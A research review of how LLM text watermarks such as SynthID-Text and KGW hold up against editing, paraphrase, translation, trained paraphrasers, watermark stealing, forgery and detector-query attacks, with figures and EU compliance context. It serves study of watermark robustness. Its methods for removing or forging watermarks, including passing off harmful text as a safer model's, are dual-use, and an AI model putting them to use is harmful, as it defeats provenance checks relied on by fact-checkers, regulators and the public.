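The human-written solutions to Lee and colleagues' three sets of Python problems average only 57 tokens. Watermarks in code this short can be hard to detect even when the code is unedited. In Choi and colleagues' tests on short functions, STONE, a KGW variant that leaves syntax tokens unmarked, caught only 42.8% at a 1% FPR before any attack. Detection improves with longer code. On whole Python classes, whose human-written versions average 352 tokens, KGW reached an AUC of 0.94 and SWEET 0.98.

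A watermark can also remain detectable after a few edits if there is more code to test. In Suresh and colleagues' test of KGW on LLaMA, the detection rate was 57% after five renames in roughly 300 tokens. If the scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, detecting 95% would take about 640 tokens with the same density of changes. If error-handling blocks were added instead, it would take about 1,300 tokens, or 13 typical functions.

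Obfuscation is different because it changes the whole program, however long it is. The average AUC of 0.52 for KGW corresponds to an average z only about 0.06 above that of unmarked code. Even if the watermark caused that difference, raising it to 4 would take roughly 4,000 times as much code.

Code written for larger programming tasks doesn't necessarily have a stronger watermark either. Zhang and colleagues had an AI agent fix 50 problems in real software projects and tested the lines it added for the watermark. Across the seven KGW settings that kept more than 80% of the agent's success rate, the AUC averaged 0.61, and obfuscation lowered it to 0.49. The strongest watermark reached an AUC of 0.77, but with it the agent solved 16% of the problems instead of 44%. Obfuscating a fix took 0.23 seconds on average.

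## Tests of SynthID-Text, the method behind the Gemini and Claude watermarks

SynthID-Text matters more in practice than the other schemes because both Gemini and Claude use it. Researchers have tested how well it survives editing by running the published method on small open models, but nobody appears to have published a test of edited text on Google's or Anthropic's own detector.

### Where the watermark is in use

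Google has applied SynthID-Text to Gemini's output since 2024, according to Bergmann (2026) in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*. At first, Google said, only text from the app and the website was watermarked. Consistent with that, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) reported in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* that December that they had found no reliable sign of a watermark in text from Gemini 1.5's programming interface.

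Anthropic announced its own version in August 2026. Two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, had it by mid-September. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models with text watermarks, including some released well before the announcement. For six of the older ones, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the default sampling settings. The watermark applies worldwide, not just in the EU. Older systems had until 2 December to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

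Anthropic's detector is in private preview. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply for access, and so can some companies that have to check their own Claude output. Stellman (2026) pointed out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most other people still had no way to test a text in late November.

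### The limits Anthropic describes

Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, but that a rewrite replacing every word will. Most editing falls between the two. Anthropic doesn't specify how many preceding words the key works with, saying only "a few words that come before". If Claude's version uses four tokens of context, as the published scheme does, replacing a random half of the tokens would leave about 3% of the evidence. In that case, an editor could hide the watermark in most documents long before replacing every word. The help page is worded more cautiously than the announcement. It lists heavy editing, paraphrasing, translation and mixing with other writing as reasons the detector might find nothing.

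Some of Claude's output, including short passages, factual statements and code, carries little watermark to begin with. If someone asks Claude to correct only an essay's grammar and punctuation, only the corrections can carry the watermark.

If a novelist writes a chapter in Polish and Claude translates it into English, the English version is watermarked because Claude chose every word of it. Anthropic accepts that a positive result means only that Claude was probably involved at some point, and doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it.

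### Four attacks on 200-token texts

*Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of editing on text with a SynthID-Text watermark. Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, a small open model, generated the watermarked text by continuing passages from the web. The researchers compared 200 of these continuations with 200 human-written texts, all 200 tokens long.

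| Attack | F1 | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 100% | 0% |
| Synonyms, up to 70% of words | 0.884 | 82.0% | 3.5% |
| Mild paraphrase by DIPPER | 0.842 | 89.5% | 23.0% |
| Ten times as much unmarked text added | 0.788 | 99.5% | 53.0% |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.711 | 67.5% | 22.5% |

The F1 scores make the detector look better than it is. With equal numbers of marked and unmarked texts, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.667, so one that scores 0.711 is close to useless. The researchers also chose a new threshold for each attack to get the highest F1. Someone using the detector in practice can't do that, because they don't know what has been done to the text.

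The attacks are easier to compare at a fixed false positive rate. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would catch roughly half to two-thirds of the texts with synonym substitutions, a little over a third of the paraphrases and about one in eight of the round-trip translations. If every text also keeps the same share of its watermark evidence, catching 95% would take about 800 tokens of paraphrased text or 2,200 tokens of translated text. Han and colleagues didn't vary the length, so these estimates are untested.

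The copy-paste result is the most misleading. The detector flagged 53% of the human texts and its AUC was only 0.62, so its TPR of 99.5% doesn't show that dilution hardly matters. When the added text was 20 times as long as the watermarked passage, the AUC fell to about 0.5 or less, yet the F1 was still 0.775.

Differences in length probably explain this odd combination. A diluted document had about 2,200 tokens, and an average over that many varies much less than an average over 200. If the human texts stayed at 200 tokens, their scores would have spread widely around one half, while the diluted texts' scores would have fallen in a narrow band just above it. A threshold just below that band would catch nearly all the diluted texts and about half of the human ones. In a second run, the FPR was 43.5% and the F1 was 0.821, which also suggests that the exact figures mean little. A search such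 as WinMax might still have found the pasted passage.

The synonym result looks too good, probably because the program changed far fewer than 70% of the words. With four tokens of context, replacing a random 70% of tokens should leave only 0.2% of the evidence and make the detector no better than chance, but the AUC was above 0.94. The program hid a word and filled the gap with the most likely prediction from the language model BERT, which may often have been the original word. It also skipped words without synonyms and stopped when it ran out of candidates.

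The researchers used very light paraphrases, setting DIPPER to change about 10% of the vocabulary with slight reordering. The settings in Krishna and colleagues' tests ranged from 20% to 60%. Even these light paraphrases lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.91. A nominal 5% change without reordering weakened detection slightly more than a 10% change, so the amount DIPPER changes may not closely match such small settings.

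### Better translators leave more of the watermark

The F1 varied somewhat with the language used for the round trip, from 0.819 through Japanese and 0.813 through Italian to 0.738 through French and 0.711 through Chinese. Similarity to English can't explain why the F1 was higher through Japanese than through French. Han and colleagues suspected that the translator, a small model that handles 200 languages, caused the differences.

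They checked this by also using Google Translate on the same kind of text, watermarked with SynGuard, their extension of SynthID-Text. After a round trip, the F1 was between 0.777 and 0.848 with the small model, depending on the language, and between 0.929 and 0.942 with Google Translate, where the language made little difference. An attacker who uses a good translator to get readable text therefore also keeps more of the watermark, at least if the translator doesn't deliberately rephrase.

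SynGuard adds SIR's meaning-based preferences to SynthID-Text's tournament. It raised the F1 to 0.965 after synonym replacement, 0.923 after paraphrasing, 0.891 after copy-pasting and 0.777 after translation through Chinese, but each text took about twice as long to generate.

The paper also offers a proof that the watermark very probably survives any edit that preserves the meaning. The proof relies on SIR's preference for a given token changing little when the context keeps its meaning. But a paraphrase also changes the token, and SIR may favour "big" and disfavour "large" in the same context. In the translation test, the detector fell short of the theorem, catching only 68% of the texts and flagging 7% of the human ones.

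### Longer texts and a stricter threshold

Jovanović and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, ran a test that was harder for the attacker. They used Llama-2-7B with SynthID-Text's default settings to write texts averaging 1,000 tokens. DIPPER then paraphrased these to about 900 tokens. An attempt counted as successful only if the paraphrase kept the meaning, as measured by P-SP, and the detector missed it at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

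DIPPER alone succeeded against SynthID-Text more than 90% of the time, compared with 2% and 26% against two earlier green-list watermarks. When the attacker first studied a large collection of the watermarked model's answers and used what it learned to guide DIPPER, the success rates rose to nearly 100% for SynthID-Text and to 90% and 85% for the earlier two.

The researchers attribute most of SynthID-Text's weakness to its four-token context, as the survival formula would predict. The tournament seems to add slightly to it. But both features make the watermark harder to forge. An attacker who had learned from the model's answers could forge the older green-list watermarks in over 80% of attempts, compared with only 4% for SynthID-Text. With three times as many answers, the rate for SynthID-Text rose to 15%.

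Jovanović and colleagues cite a similar result from Google DeepMind. In the supplement to the original SynthID-Text paper, paraphrasing lowered the AUC to 0.7 for texts of 1,000 tokens. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, a detector with an FPR of 0.1% would catch about 1% of the paraphrased texts.

Paraphrased text becomes easier to detect as it gets longer, but only slowly. If over 90% of 900-token paraphrases escape detection at a false positive rate of 0.1%, their average score is at most about 1.8 standard deviations above that of unmarked text. To catch 95% of texts paraphrased to the same degree, each would need to be at least 6,000 tokens long. Google DeepMind's AUC implies an even weaker remaining signal, and raising the average score to 4 standard deviations above that of unmarked text would take nearly 30,000 tokens.

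These results look much worse than the 42.3% detection rate that Schäfer and colleagues measured after paraphrasing, but much of the difference comes from the detection threshold. They used a nominal false positive rate of 1%. At 0.1%, the same scores would give a detection rate of about 17%.

Two other studies of open versions also found that rewriting damages the watermark more than small edits do. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), paraphrasing removed the watermark from 58 of the 59 texts in which the detector had originally found it. *Vaporizer* (2026) reports that swapping and deleting words had a limited effect, and that replacing more than about 15% of words with synonyms quickly produced grammatical errors.

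### How far the results apply to Gemini and Claude

*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) distinguishes a family of watermarks from a particular deployment. Anyone can test SynthID-Text as published, but Google and Anthropic haven't released the exact configurations they use. Tests on small models could therefore overstate or understate how well the real systems perform.

A large chat model often has less choice between words than a small model continuing web text, so its watermark may start out weaker. But the companies may use a shorter context or a better detector, which could make the watermark easier to detect after editing. Jovanović and colleagues describe a detector trained on a model's watermarked answers, so it detects some of the model's style as well as the watermark. It might detect some edited texts that the ordinary average score misses, although they tested it only against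 forgery.

*Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) describes a November audit of Claude. The researchers had no access to Anthropic's detector, so they relied on prompts and Claude's answers, with an open model for comparison. They found that one small implementation choice could hide a working watermark from their tests.

SynthID-Text normally leaves a token unmarked if the same context has already occurred in the answer. An implementation could also count contexts in the user's prompt as already used. A researcher who put a chosen context in the prompt and tested the next word for bias would then find none, even if the rest of the answer were watermarked. The audit doesn't show whether Claude works this way. Copied text already carries little watermark because the model has little choice of words, and if Claude does work this way, passages it copies from the prompt while editing would carry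 even less.

Independent researchers can now apply for access to Anthropic's detector, so a direct test should be possible. They could edit a few hundred Claude answers in known ways, run each version through the detector and do the same with human text to measure false positives. This would show how well the watermark survives those edits without revealing the key or the configuration.

### The removal tools of August 2026

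Developers released tools for removing Claude's watermark within days of the announcement. The most popular was an open-source project by Guillaume Meyer, a Paris entrepreneur, who said the first version took about five hours to build. It had more than 4,500 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by 13 August and more than 14,000 by 19 August. In the United States, Google searches for "AI watermark remover" rose by 60% in a week (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools*).

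Many of the tools mainly stripped metadata and hidden characters, which doesn't affect a watermark in the choice of words. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reported on 13 August that some developers, including Meyer, admitted that their tools couldn't yet do the necessary rewriting. Six days later, Stanciuc described Meyer's tool as also rewriting the text, so Meyer may have added this feature by then. The tool still came with no guarantee that the watermark was gone.

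Nobody outside Anthropic could check the developers' claims, because the company hadn't released a detector. A developer could run the published version of SynthID-Text with a different key and show that a tool removes that watermark, but this would prove little about Claude's watermark. Commercial AI-text detectors wouldn't help either, because they test for typical AI phrasing rather than the keyed pattern and can't show whether a watermark remains.

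The experiments on open models suggest a tool that thoroughly rewrites the text would often remove the watermark. SC Media also warned of a security risk, since people were installing new software whose main claim they couldn't verify.

Meyer told reporters that he supports attribution but objects to a watermark that treats authorship as all or nothing. Anthropic's account of the detector's limits partly supports his objection.

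### What the EU code requires after editing

Anthropic has signed a voluntary code on how to comply with the AI Act. The other signatories, out of about 190, include OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) requires an imperceptible watermark in plain text longer than 200 tokens. It exempts shorter texts because current methods often can't mark them with even basic reliability, but the limit is expected to fall as methods improve. Images and documents generally need signed metadata as well as a watermark, but plain text needs only the watermark because it can't carry metadata.

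Under the code, marks should withstand ordinary processing, including word substitution, lookalike letters, inserted and deleted characters, paraphrasing and "translation cycles". This list covers most of the attacks researchers have used against SynthID-Text. Companies must also assess how well their marks resist deliberate removal.

However, both duties apply only as far as is technically feasible and in line with the state of the art. The code sets no minimum detection rate after editing, and companies can use their own tests until common benchmarks exist. A company whose watermark usually disappears after a paraphrase could therefore argue that no available method does better. Schäfer and colleagues' comparison somewhat weakens that argument, because four of the schemes they tested kept more of their detection rate after paraphrasing than SynthID-Text did.

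The 200-token limit is also a poor guide to edited text. Han and colleagues' detector was perfect on unedited 200-token texts, but almost useless once they had been translated into Chinese and back. A company that measures reliability only on unedited text will get a much lower minimum length than one that includes edited text. *Watermarking* (2026) notes that length, language and topic can all affect a detector's scores, so results for one kind of text may not apply to another.

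The code allows companies to restrict their text detectors to verified experts because the results may mislead the public. This exception lasts only until more reliable methods become standard. Restricted access also makes it harder for attackers to refine their edits, since they can't check whether an edit has removed the watermark.

Signatories also promise not to offer or promote tools whose purpose is to get around the marks. The promise doesn't bind independent developers who haven't signed, and it doesn't seem to cover general chatbots, which can paraphrase or translate but have many other uses.

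### When a second model adds its own watermark

Watermark collision occurs when a chatbot rewrites watermarked text and its own watermark replaces or overlaps with the existing one. *Lost in Overlap* (2024) studied this by watermarking texts, then applying a different watermark while paraphrasing them, translating them into French and back, or replacing some of their words. *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024) warns that an attacker could use a strong watermark to erase a weaker one.

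When one model partly rewrites another's answer, the first model's watermark weakens much more than the second's. Suppose that Gemini writes an answer and Claude rewrites it, choosing new words at a random half of the positions and copying the rest. With four tokens of context, only about 3% of Gemini's evidence survives, so Google's detector would need roughly 1,000 times as much text as for the unedited answer. Claude generated the whole final version, so all the contexts match its key. Because it had a real choice at only half of the positions, Anthropic's detector would need about four times as much text as for an answer that Claude wrote freely.

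If Claude only corrects the punctuation in a text written by Gemini, most of Gemini's watermark should survive and Claude's will be too faint to detect. If Claude rewrites the text moderately, both watermarks might be too weak to detect in a short text.

Someone checking a text has to try several detectors or know which model wrote the final version. The EU code requires signatories to make this easier by 2 February 2027. They can build a shared detection service, agree on a standard way to send a text to the right detectors, or add a public signal that identifies the detector to use. A service that runs many detectors would need stricter thresholds to limit false positives.

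Wang and Li propose a shared watermark, ByteMark, that would avoid the search. In their experiments, a rewriting model that used ByteMark put the watermark back into its output, so one detector could track a text through several models. A model that didn't use ByteMark could still remove the watermark.

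## Attacks fitted to a particular watermark

A paraphraser such as DIPPER changes a text in the same way whichever watermark it carries, but an attacker who knows something about the watermark can target it. Some attackers have only the text, while others know how the scheme works, which is often public even when the key is secret. Attackers may also collect many of the model's answers, or submit texts to the detector and see how it responds.

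The same knowledge can help someone forge a watermark. A forger makes the detector flag a text that the watermarked model didn't write, for example to blame a company's chatbot for a defamatory article.

### Guessing where the watermark is

An attacker with only the text can't see which tokens are green, but can guess where the watermark could have affected the choice of word. The attacker can use an open language model to estimate how predictable each word was. A surprising word probably comes from a position where several words would have fitted. The SIRA attack rewrites only the passages that look suspicious by this measure. Bias inversion, a 2025 attack, has a language model rewrite the text while making the words that probably carry the watermark less likely to appear.

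Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, compared SIRA with DIPPER and with simply asking a language model to reword the text. They used six watermarks and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and aimed for a false positive rate of 1%. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of texts detected before the attack that escaped detection after it. The figure in brackets is the share of all texts that escaped detection and got an acceptable grade from Prometheus, a language model that judges quality.

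| Watermarked text | DIPPER | Ordinary rewording | SIRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW, Llama | 78% (63%) | 67% (57%) | 82% (42%) |
| KGW, Qwen | 75% (61%) | 88% (72%) | 91% (74%) |
| KGW, Mistral | 88% (71%) | 82% (78%) | 89% (44%) |
| Unigram, Llama | 75% (46%) | 75% (53%) | 96% (43%) |
| Unigram, Qwen | 85% (57%) | 98% (78%) | 95% (65%) |

SIRA removed the most watermarks on average, but ordinary rewording did best for all six schemes when quality was taken into account. Quality accounts for only part of the gap between the two figures, because the second also includes texts that the detector missed before the attack. For KGW on Llama, that effect is small. About 45% of the texts that escaped detection after SIRA failed the quality test, compared with about 13% after DIPPER.

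### Training a paraphraser without the key

An attacker who knows how a watermarking scheme works can make up keys and practise removing the watermarks they produce. Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, trained small paraphrasers this way. They watermarked text from an open model with random keys, paraphrased it several times and checked each version for the watermark with their own detector. They trained the paraphrasers to prefer versions that had lost the watermark but kept their quality.

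Because the keys kept changing, the paraphraser couldn't memorise a green list. It learned methods that work against any key, such as reusing fewer word sequences from the original. The attacker never needed to see text with the real watermark. The paraphrasers had between 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and training took less than seven hours of GPU time and cost under $10.

The researchers tested four schemes, including KGW and Aaronson's, on texts of up to 512 tokens. At a 1% false positive rate, at least 96.6% of the texts escaped detection when the paraphraser had been trained on the same scheme, and at least 94.3% when it had been trained on a different one. On text from Llama-3.1-70B with Aaronson's watermark, 61.8% escaped detection after paraphrasing by an untrained Llama-2-7B and 86.1% after paraphrasing by GPT-3.5. Less than 20% escaped after synonym substitution or word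 swaps.

Diaa and colleagues suggest that training against one scheme helps against the others because all four work on tokens. In another test, on texts of up to 256 tokens, a paraphraser trained only on Aaronson's scheme also worked well against Unigram, SynthID-Text and SIR.

A stronger watermark didn't help much. When the researchers doubled KGW's δ from 4 to 8, the trained paraphraser still got about 96% of texts past the detector, while the quality score of the watermarked text itself fell from 0.95 to 0.71. (The paper's table appears to have its headings for evasion and quality swapped.)

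The claim that the attack has a negligible effect on quality is less certain. The main measure of quality was a language model's grade for each text as an answer to the original prompt, which doesn't directly test whether the paraphrase kept the original content. In one published example, an essay on *Don Quixote* mentions the windmills Quixote takes for giants and a puppet play he takes for real. The trained model's paraphrase leaves out both, while the untrained model's keeps them.

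### Learning a fixed green list

An attacker with samples of a model's output can start to learn the real watermark. If the model writes "big" more often than people do and "large" less often, "big" is probably green. Under Unigram, the green list never changes, so what the attacker learns about each word stays valid.

*Revisiting the Robustness of Watermarking to Paraphrasing Attacks* (Rastogi and Pruthi, 2024) compared word frequencies in watermarked LLaMA-7B output with those in ordinary web text. About 200,000 tokens of output, or roughly 800 short answers, were enough to identify most of the green tokens the model used. Rare tokens were harder to classify, but their rarity means they matter little.

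The researchers then had DIPPER paraphrase 200-token texts while avoiding words they believed were green. The table gives the share of texts the detector flagged at a 1% false positive rate. ATW, like SIR, chooses its favoured tokens based on the meaning of the preceding text.

| Attack | Unigram | SIR | ATW |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 93.3% | 96.5% |
| Light paraphrase | 88.7% | 45.5% | 67.2% |
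| Light paraphrase avoiding green words | 3.2% | 7.3% | 57.2% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 62.8% | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Heavy paraphrase avoiding green words | 0.2% | 3.8% | 33.7% |

Against Unigram and SIR, guided light paraphrases removed far more of the watermark than unguided heavy ones and changed the meaning only slightly more. For Unigram, the median P-SP was 0.87 for guided light paraphrases and 0.90 for unguided heavy ones. Guided heavy paraphrases scored 0.78, still above the researchers' minimum of 0.76 for preserving the meaning.

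On text unlike its training data, SIR's neural network produced much the same green list whatever the context, although the list is meant to change with the topic. This made SIR easier to learn than it should have been. ATW's network worked better on unfamiliar text, so a single estimated list was much less useful against it.

### Learning a list that depends on context

Under KGW, the attacker has to learn which tokens are green after each context. With a hash context of three tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible contexts, and no attacker could collect enough text to cover them all.

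Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, found that attackers don't need to. Their main target was a version of KGW that Kirchenbauer and colleagues had recommended for its resistance to paraphrasing. It uses the "minimum" rule, applied to the three preceding tokens and the candidate token. This rule helps the watermark survive editing, but it also means that a single token often decides the colour, so an attacker can learn a lot from how often words appear near one particular token.

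The researchers collected 30,000 answers from the watermarked model, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024, though about 10,000 would have been nearly as good. They compared these answers with text from another open model and used the differences to guide DIPPER away from tokens that were probably green. The attacker pays for the answers only once and can then attack any number of texts.

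In the removal test, the original texts averaged more than 1,000 tokens and the paraphrases about 900. A paraphrase counted as a success only if it had a P-SP of at least 0.7 and escaped a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The table gives success rates averaged over four sets of texts.

| Watermark | DIPPER alone | DIPPER with learned colours |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 7% | 82% |
| KGW, h = 1 | 32% | 81% |
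| KGW, h = 3, minimum rule | 2% | 82% |
| KGW, h = 3, ordinary hash | 81% | 97% |

Five rounds of ordinary DIPPER succeeded 24% of the time on average against the minimum rule, so repeated paraphrasing did not work as well as knowing the colours. Against the ordinary hash, DIPPER usually succeeded without the learned colours, and adding them helped much less than it did against the minimum rule.

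This may partly explain why Li and colleagues reached a less alarming conclusion. In their tests on KGW, attacks that first learned the watermark often did worse than ordinary rewording when the quality of the output was taken into account. Ordinary rewording already removed KGW from 67% to 88% of the texts, so learning the watermark first had less room to improve on it. The studies also measured quality differently, since P-SP compares meaning and Prometheus grades the writing.

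### Forging a watermark

To forge the watermark, Jovanović and colleagues reversed the attack and made an ordinary model favour the tokens that were probably green. The forged answers averaged about 450 tokens. When Mistral-7B was used to forge the minimum rule's watermark, 80% to 87% of the answers both passed as watermarked at a 0.1% false positive rate and got an acceptable grade from GPT-4. The ordinary hash with the same context length was harder to forge, with success rates of 54% to 77%.

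The attack also worked for harmful requests. One of the watermarked models refused all of them, but Mistral-7B refused only 4%. An attacker could therefore use Mistral-7B to write harmful text that seemed to come from the safer model.

If an attacker can learn a watermark from the model's answers, that knowledge helps them both forge and remove it. Researchers had expected schemes that are easier to forge to be harder to remove, and this trade-off does hold for an attacker who knows nothing about the key.

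Soheil Feizi, a co-author of Sadasivan and colleagues' 2023 study of repeated paraphrasing, said in MIT Technology Review's *It’s easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) that the results are a reason for caution in using such detectors on a large scale. Jovanović still considered watermarks the most promising way to detect AI text.

More recent forgery attacks need far fewer samples. *RLSpoofer* (2026) trains a model to forge watermarks from 100 human texts paired with watermarked paraphrases, without access to a detector. The paper reports strong results against six schemes.

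The simplest forgery requires no knowledge of the watermark. Someone can take a watermarked answer and change a few words, for example by deleting "not" from a medical warning. A watermark that survives light editing will still identify the model as the source of the altered text. Making the watermark more robust therefore makes this forgery easier.

### Training on a hundred samples

Attackers can also use samples of watermarked text to train a paraphraser, instead of estimating green lists from them. *RLCracker* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with reinforcement learning. It rewarded the paraphraser for keeping the meaning, measured by P-SP, and for moving its word choices away from the watermarked model's and towards those of people.

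After training on 100 short samples, a 3-billion-parameter model removed the Unigram watermark from 98.5% of 1,500-token texts, with an average P-SP similarity of 0.92. GPT-4o succeeded on only 6.75% of them. This is some of the clearest evidence that training matters, because ordinary paraphrasers struggle to remove watermarks from texts this long. Huang and colleagues report that the method works against ten watermarking schemes.

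Liu and colleagues found that RLCracker often lost content when it attacked watermarks that a third party can add through the prompt. About 98% of its paraphrases escaped detection under the loosest requirement for keeping the content. When they counted only paraphrases with a coverage score of at least 4, the success rate fell to between 26% and 38%, depending on the watermark. Ordinary paraphrases, whose coverage scores averaged about 4.9, did as well or better against all three watermarks. RLCracker was designed for watermarks that change the model's token choices directly, so it may keep more of the content when attacking those.

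Huang and colleagues also calculate how much rewriting a watermark is guaranteed to survive. They measure the difference between the rewriter's word choices and the watermarked model's with the KL divergence, which is zero if the two are identical. If watermarked texts have an average score of μ with a standard deviation of σ, and the detector's threshold is τ, the average score stays above the threshold while the divergence is below

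(μ − τ)² / (2σ²).

With an average of 10, a threshold of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the limit is 18. Always choosing the same one of two equally likely words adds 0.69 to the divergence, so 26 such choices reach the limit. That is very light rewriting for a 400-token text, so we can infer little about real paraphrases from the guarantee.

### Comparing the cost and results

The table compares the main removal attacks. Their success rates aren't directly comparable, because the watermarks, text lengths and thresholds differ.

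| Study | What the attacker needs | Size of rewriter | Text length | Escaped detection | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diaa and colleagues | The published design, under $10 of computing | 0.5–7 billion | Up to 512 tokens | At least 96.6% at 1% FPR | Similar grades from a language model |
| Rastogi and Pruthi, Unigram | About 200,000 tokens of output | 11 billion | 200 tokens | 97–99.8% at 1% FPR | P-SP 0.78–0.87 |
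| Jovanović and colleagues, minimum rule | 30,000 answers, $42 | 11 billion | About 900 tokens | 82% at 0.1% FPR | P-SP 0.82–0.87 |
| Huang and colleagues, Unigram | 100 short samples | 3 billion | 1,500 tokens | 98.5% | P-SP 0.92 |

A strict detection threshold makes removal look easier, because a text can evade detection after losing less of its watermark. When the false positive rate was set at 10% instead of 1%, the success rate of Diaa and colleagues' attack fell to about 80% for both KGW and Aaronson's scheme. TSAPA, an evolutionary method published in 2026, succeeded more than 90% of the time on text from Qwen3 models, but that figure also depends on the threshold and text length used.

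What an attacker learns from a model's answers applies only to that model's key, whereas a paraphraser trained on random keys can work against many models. The paraphraser also had success on new schemes, but most of the schemes tested favour individual tokens, so the results don't show whether the training would work against other kinds of watermark, such as one in the order of ideas.

### When longer text no longer helps

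An ordinary paraphrase usually leaves a small excess of green tokens. A guided paraphraser can cancel this excess by using fewer green tokens in the parts it rewrites than would occur by chance.

Suppose γ = 0.25, the original green share is 0.55 and a fifth of the evidence survives. The surviving part adds 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 to the overall green share. To cancel that, the other four-fifths needs a green share of about 0.175 instead of 0.25. The attacker only needs to know enough of the colours to avoid about three in ten of the green words that would otherwise appear there. But if half of the evidence survives, even a rewriter that uses no green words in the other half can't bring the overall share down to 0.25.

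Jovanović and colleagues found both outcomes. They report median p-values, where a p-value near 1 means the text has fewer green tokens than most unmarked texts. For KGW with h = 1, the median after the guided attack was about 1 in all four tests. The green share had fallen below chance, so longer text wouldn't help the detector.

For the minimum rule, the median p-values were between 0.03 and 0.2, which correspond to z-scores of about 1.9 and 0.8. This watermark therefore remained detectable in principle, although raising those scores to 4 would take between 4,000 and 20,000 tokens. The same attack pushed the other watermark below chance.

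Rastogi and Pruthi's results show the same effect for Unigram. At a threshold that flagged 10% of human texts, the detector flagged only 1.9% of the heavily paraphrased watermarked texts, making them less likely to be flagged than human writing. For SIR, the detector flagged 10.2%, about the same rate as for human texts.

A paraphraser trained without the key can't target red tokens under KGW, because the key determines which tokens are red. It can only bring the green share close to chance. The median p-value at 500 tokens was about 0.4 for KGW text paraphrased by Diaa and colleagues' trained model, compared with 0.10 for the untrained model. If the green share stayed the same in longer texts, reaching an average score of 4 would take about 125,000 tokens after the trained model's attack and 5,000 after the untrained model's.

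An attacker can infer some of the colours from Unigram text because most of its content words are green. A paraphraser that avoids the original's words therefore also avoids green words, which may be why Diaa and colleagues' paraphrases of Unigram text had scores centred on about −1. Alternatively, the fixed list in that test may by chance have made many common words red, in which case unmarked text would also score below zero.

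### What the detector's answers give away

Access to a detector lets an attacker check whether a change has worked. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024) describes attackers who send the detector several possible next tokens and keep those that lower its confidence, or raise it if they want to forge the watermark. A forger only needs enough tokens to match the key for the text to pass the threshold.

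*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) measured how much different kinds of answers from a detector help an attacker. The watermarked texts came from Qwen2.5-7B and averaged about 360 tokens, while the forgery attacks started with human-written answers of about 220 tokens. The table gives the attacker's success rate against a detector with a 0.1% false positive rate.

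| Attack | No detector | Yes or no | Score for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by paraphrase, Aaronson's scheme | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Removal by paraphrase, KGW | 90.1% | 96.1% | 100% |
| Removal by editing 10% of words, Aaronson's scheme | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Removal by editing 10% of words, KGW | 8.6% | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Forgery by paraphrase, Aaronson's scheme | 0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
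| Forgery by paraphrase, KGW | 0.4% | 1.1% | 78.6% |
| Forgery by editing 10% of words, Aaronson's scheme | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |
| Forgery by editing 10% of words, KGW | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% |

A detector's yes-or-no answer is mainly useful for knowing when to stop paraphrasing. An attacker can try increasingly heavy paraphrases and keep the first that escapes detection, which damages the text less than starting with a heavy one. The answer hardly helps with forgery, because nearly every attempt gets the same "no" and the forger can't tell which changes are working.

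Scores for individual tokens are far more useful to an attacker because they show exactly which words to replace. Giving a single p-value for the whole text is nearly as risky, because the attacker can add or remove one word and estimate its contribution from the change in the p-value.

For removal, though, access to the detector often adds little to paraphrasing. In another test by Milis and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, removed a two-key version of Aaronson's watermark from 99.1% of texts without access to the detector. Forgery is a greater risk than removal when a detailed detector is made public.

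### Publishing half of the watermark

Milis and colleagues propose a defence that uses two keys, one public and one private. The program chooses at random which key to use for each token, and the company releases a detector for only the public key. An attacker who uses this detector can change the public key's score much more easily than the private key's. The company then tests both keys together and checks whether the two scores differ more than they should.

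This works well against heavy editing. When an attacker used token scores to replace 20% of the words, 99.9% of the texts escaped the public detector, but only 2.9% escaped the company's full test. Lighter editing was more successful against the full test, with 32.4% of texts escaping after changes to 10% of the words, compared with 6.7% when the attacker had no detector.

An attacker who knows about the second test can stop before the scores become too unequal. Paraphrasing this way removed the watermark from up to 98.7% of texts, compared with 80.7% without the detector. Editing words this way produced forgeries that passed the full test 44.7% of the time. Milis and colleagues describe the remaining risk as bounded, but a company would probably find that forgery rate unacceptable. These attacks need at least a p-value, so a public detector that returns only yes or no looks much safer.

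The public half also detected fewer full-length watermarked texts, 91% compared with 98.3% for both keys together. On the first 100 tokens alone, the rates were 24.6% and 57.7%.

### Other defences and their costs

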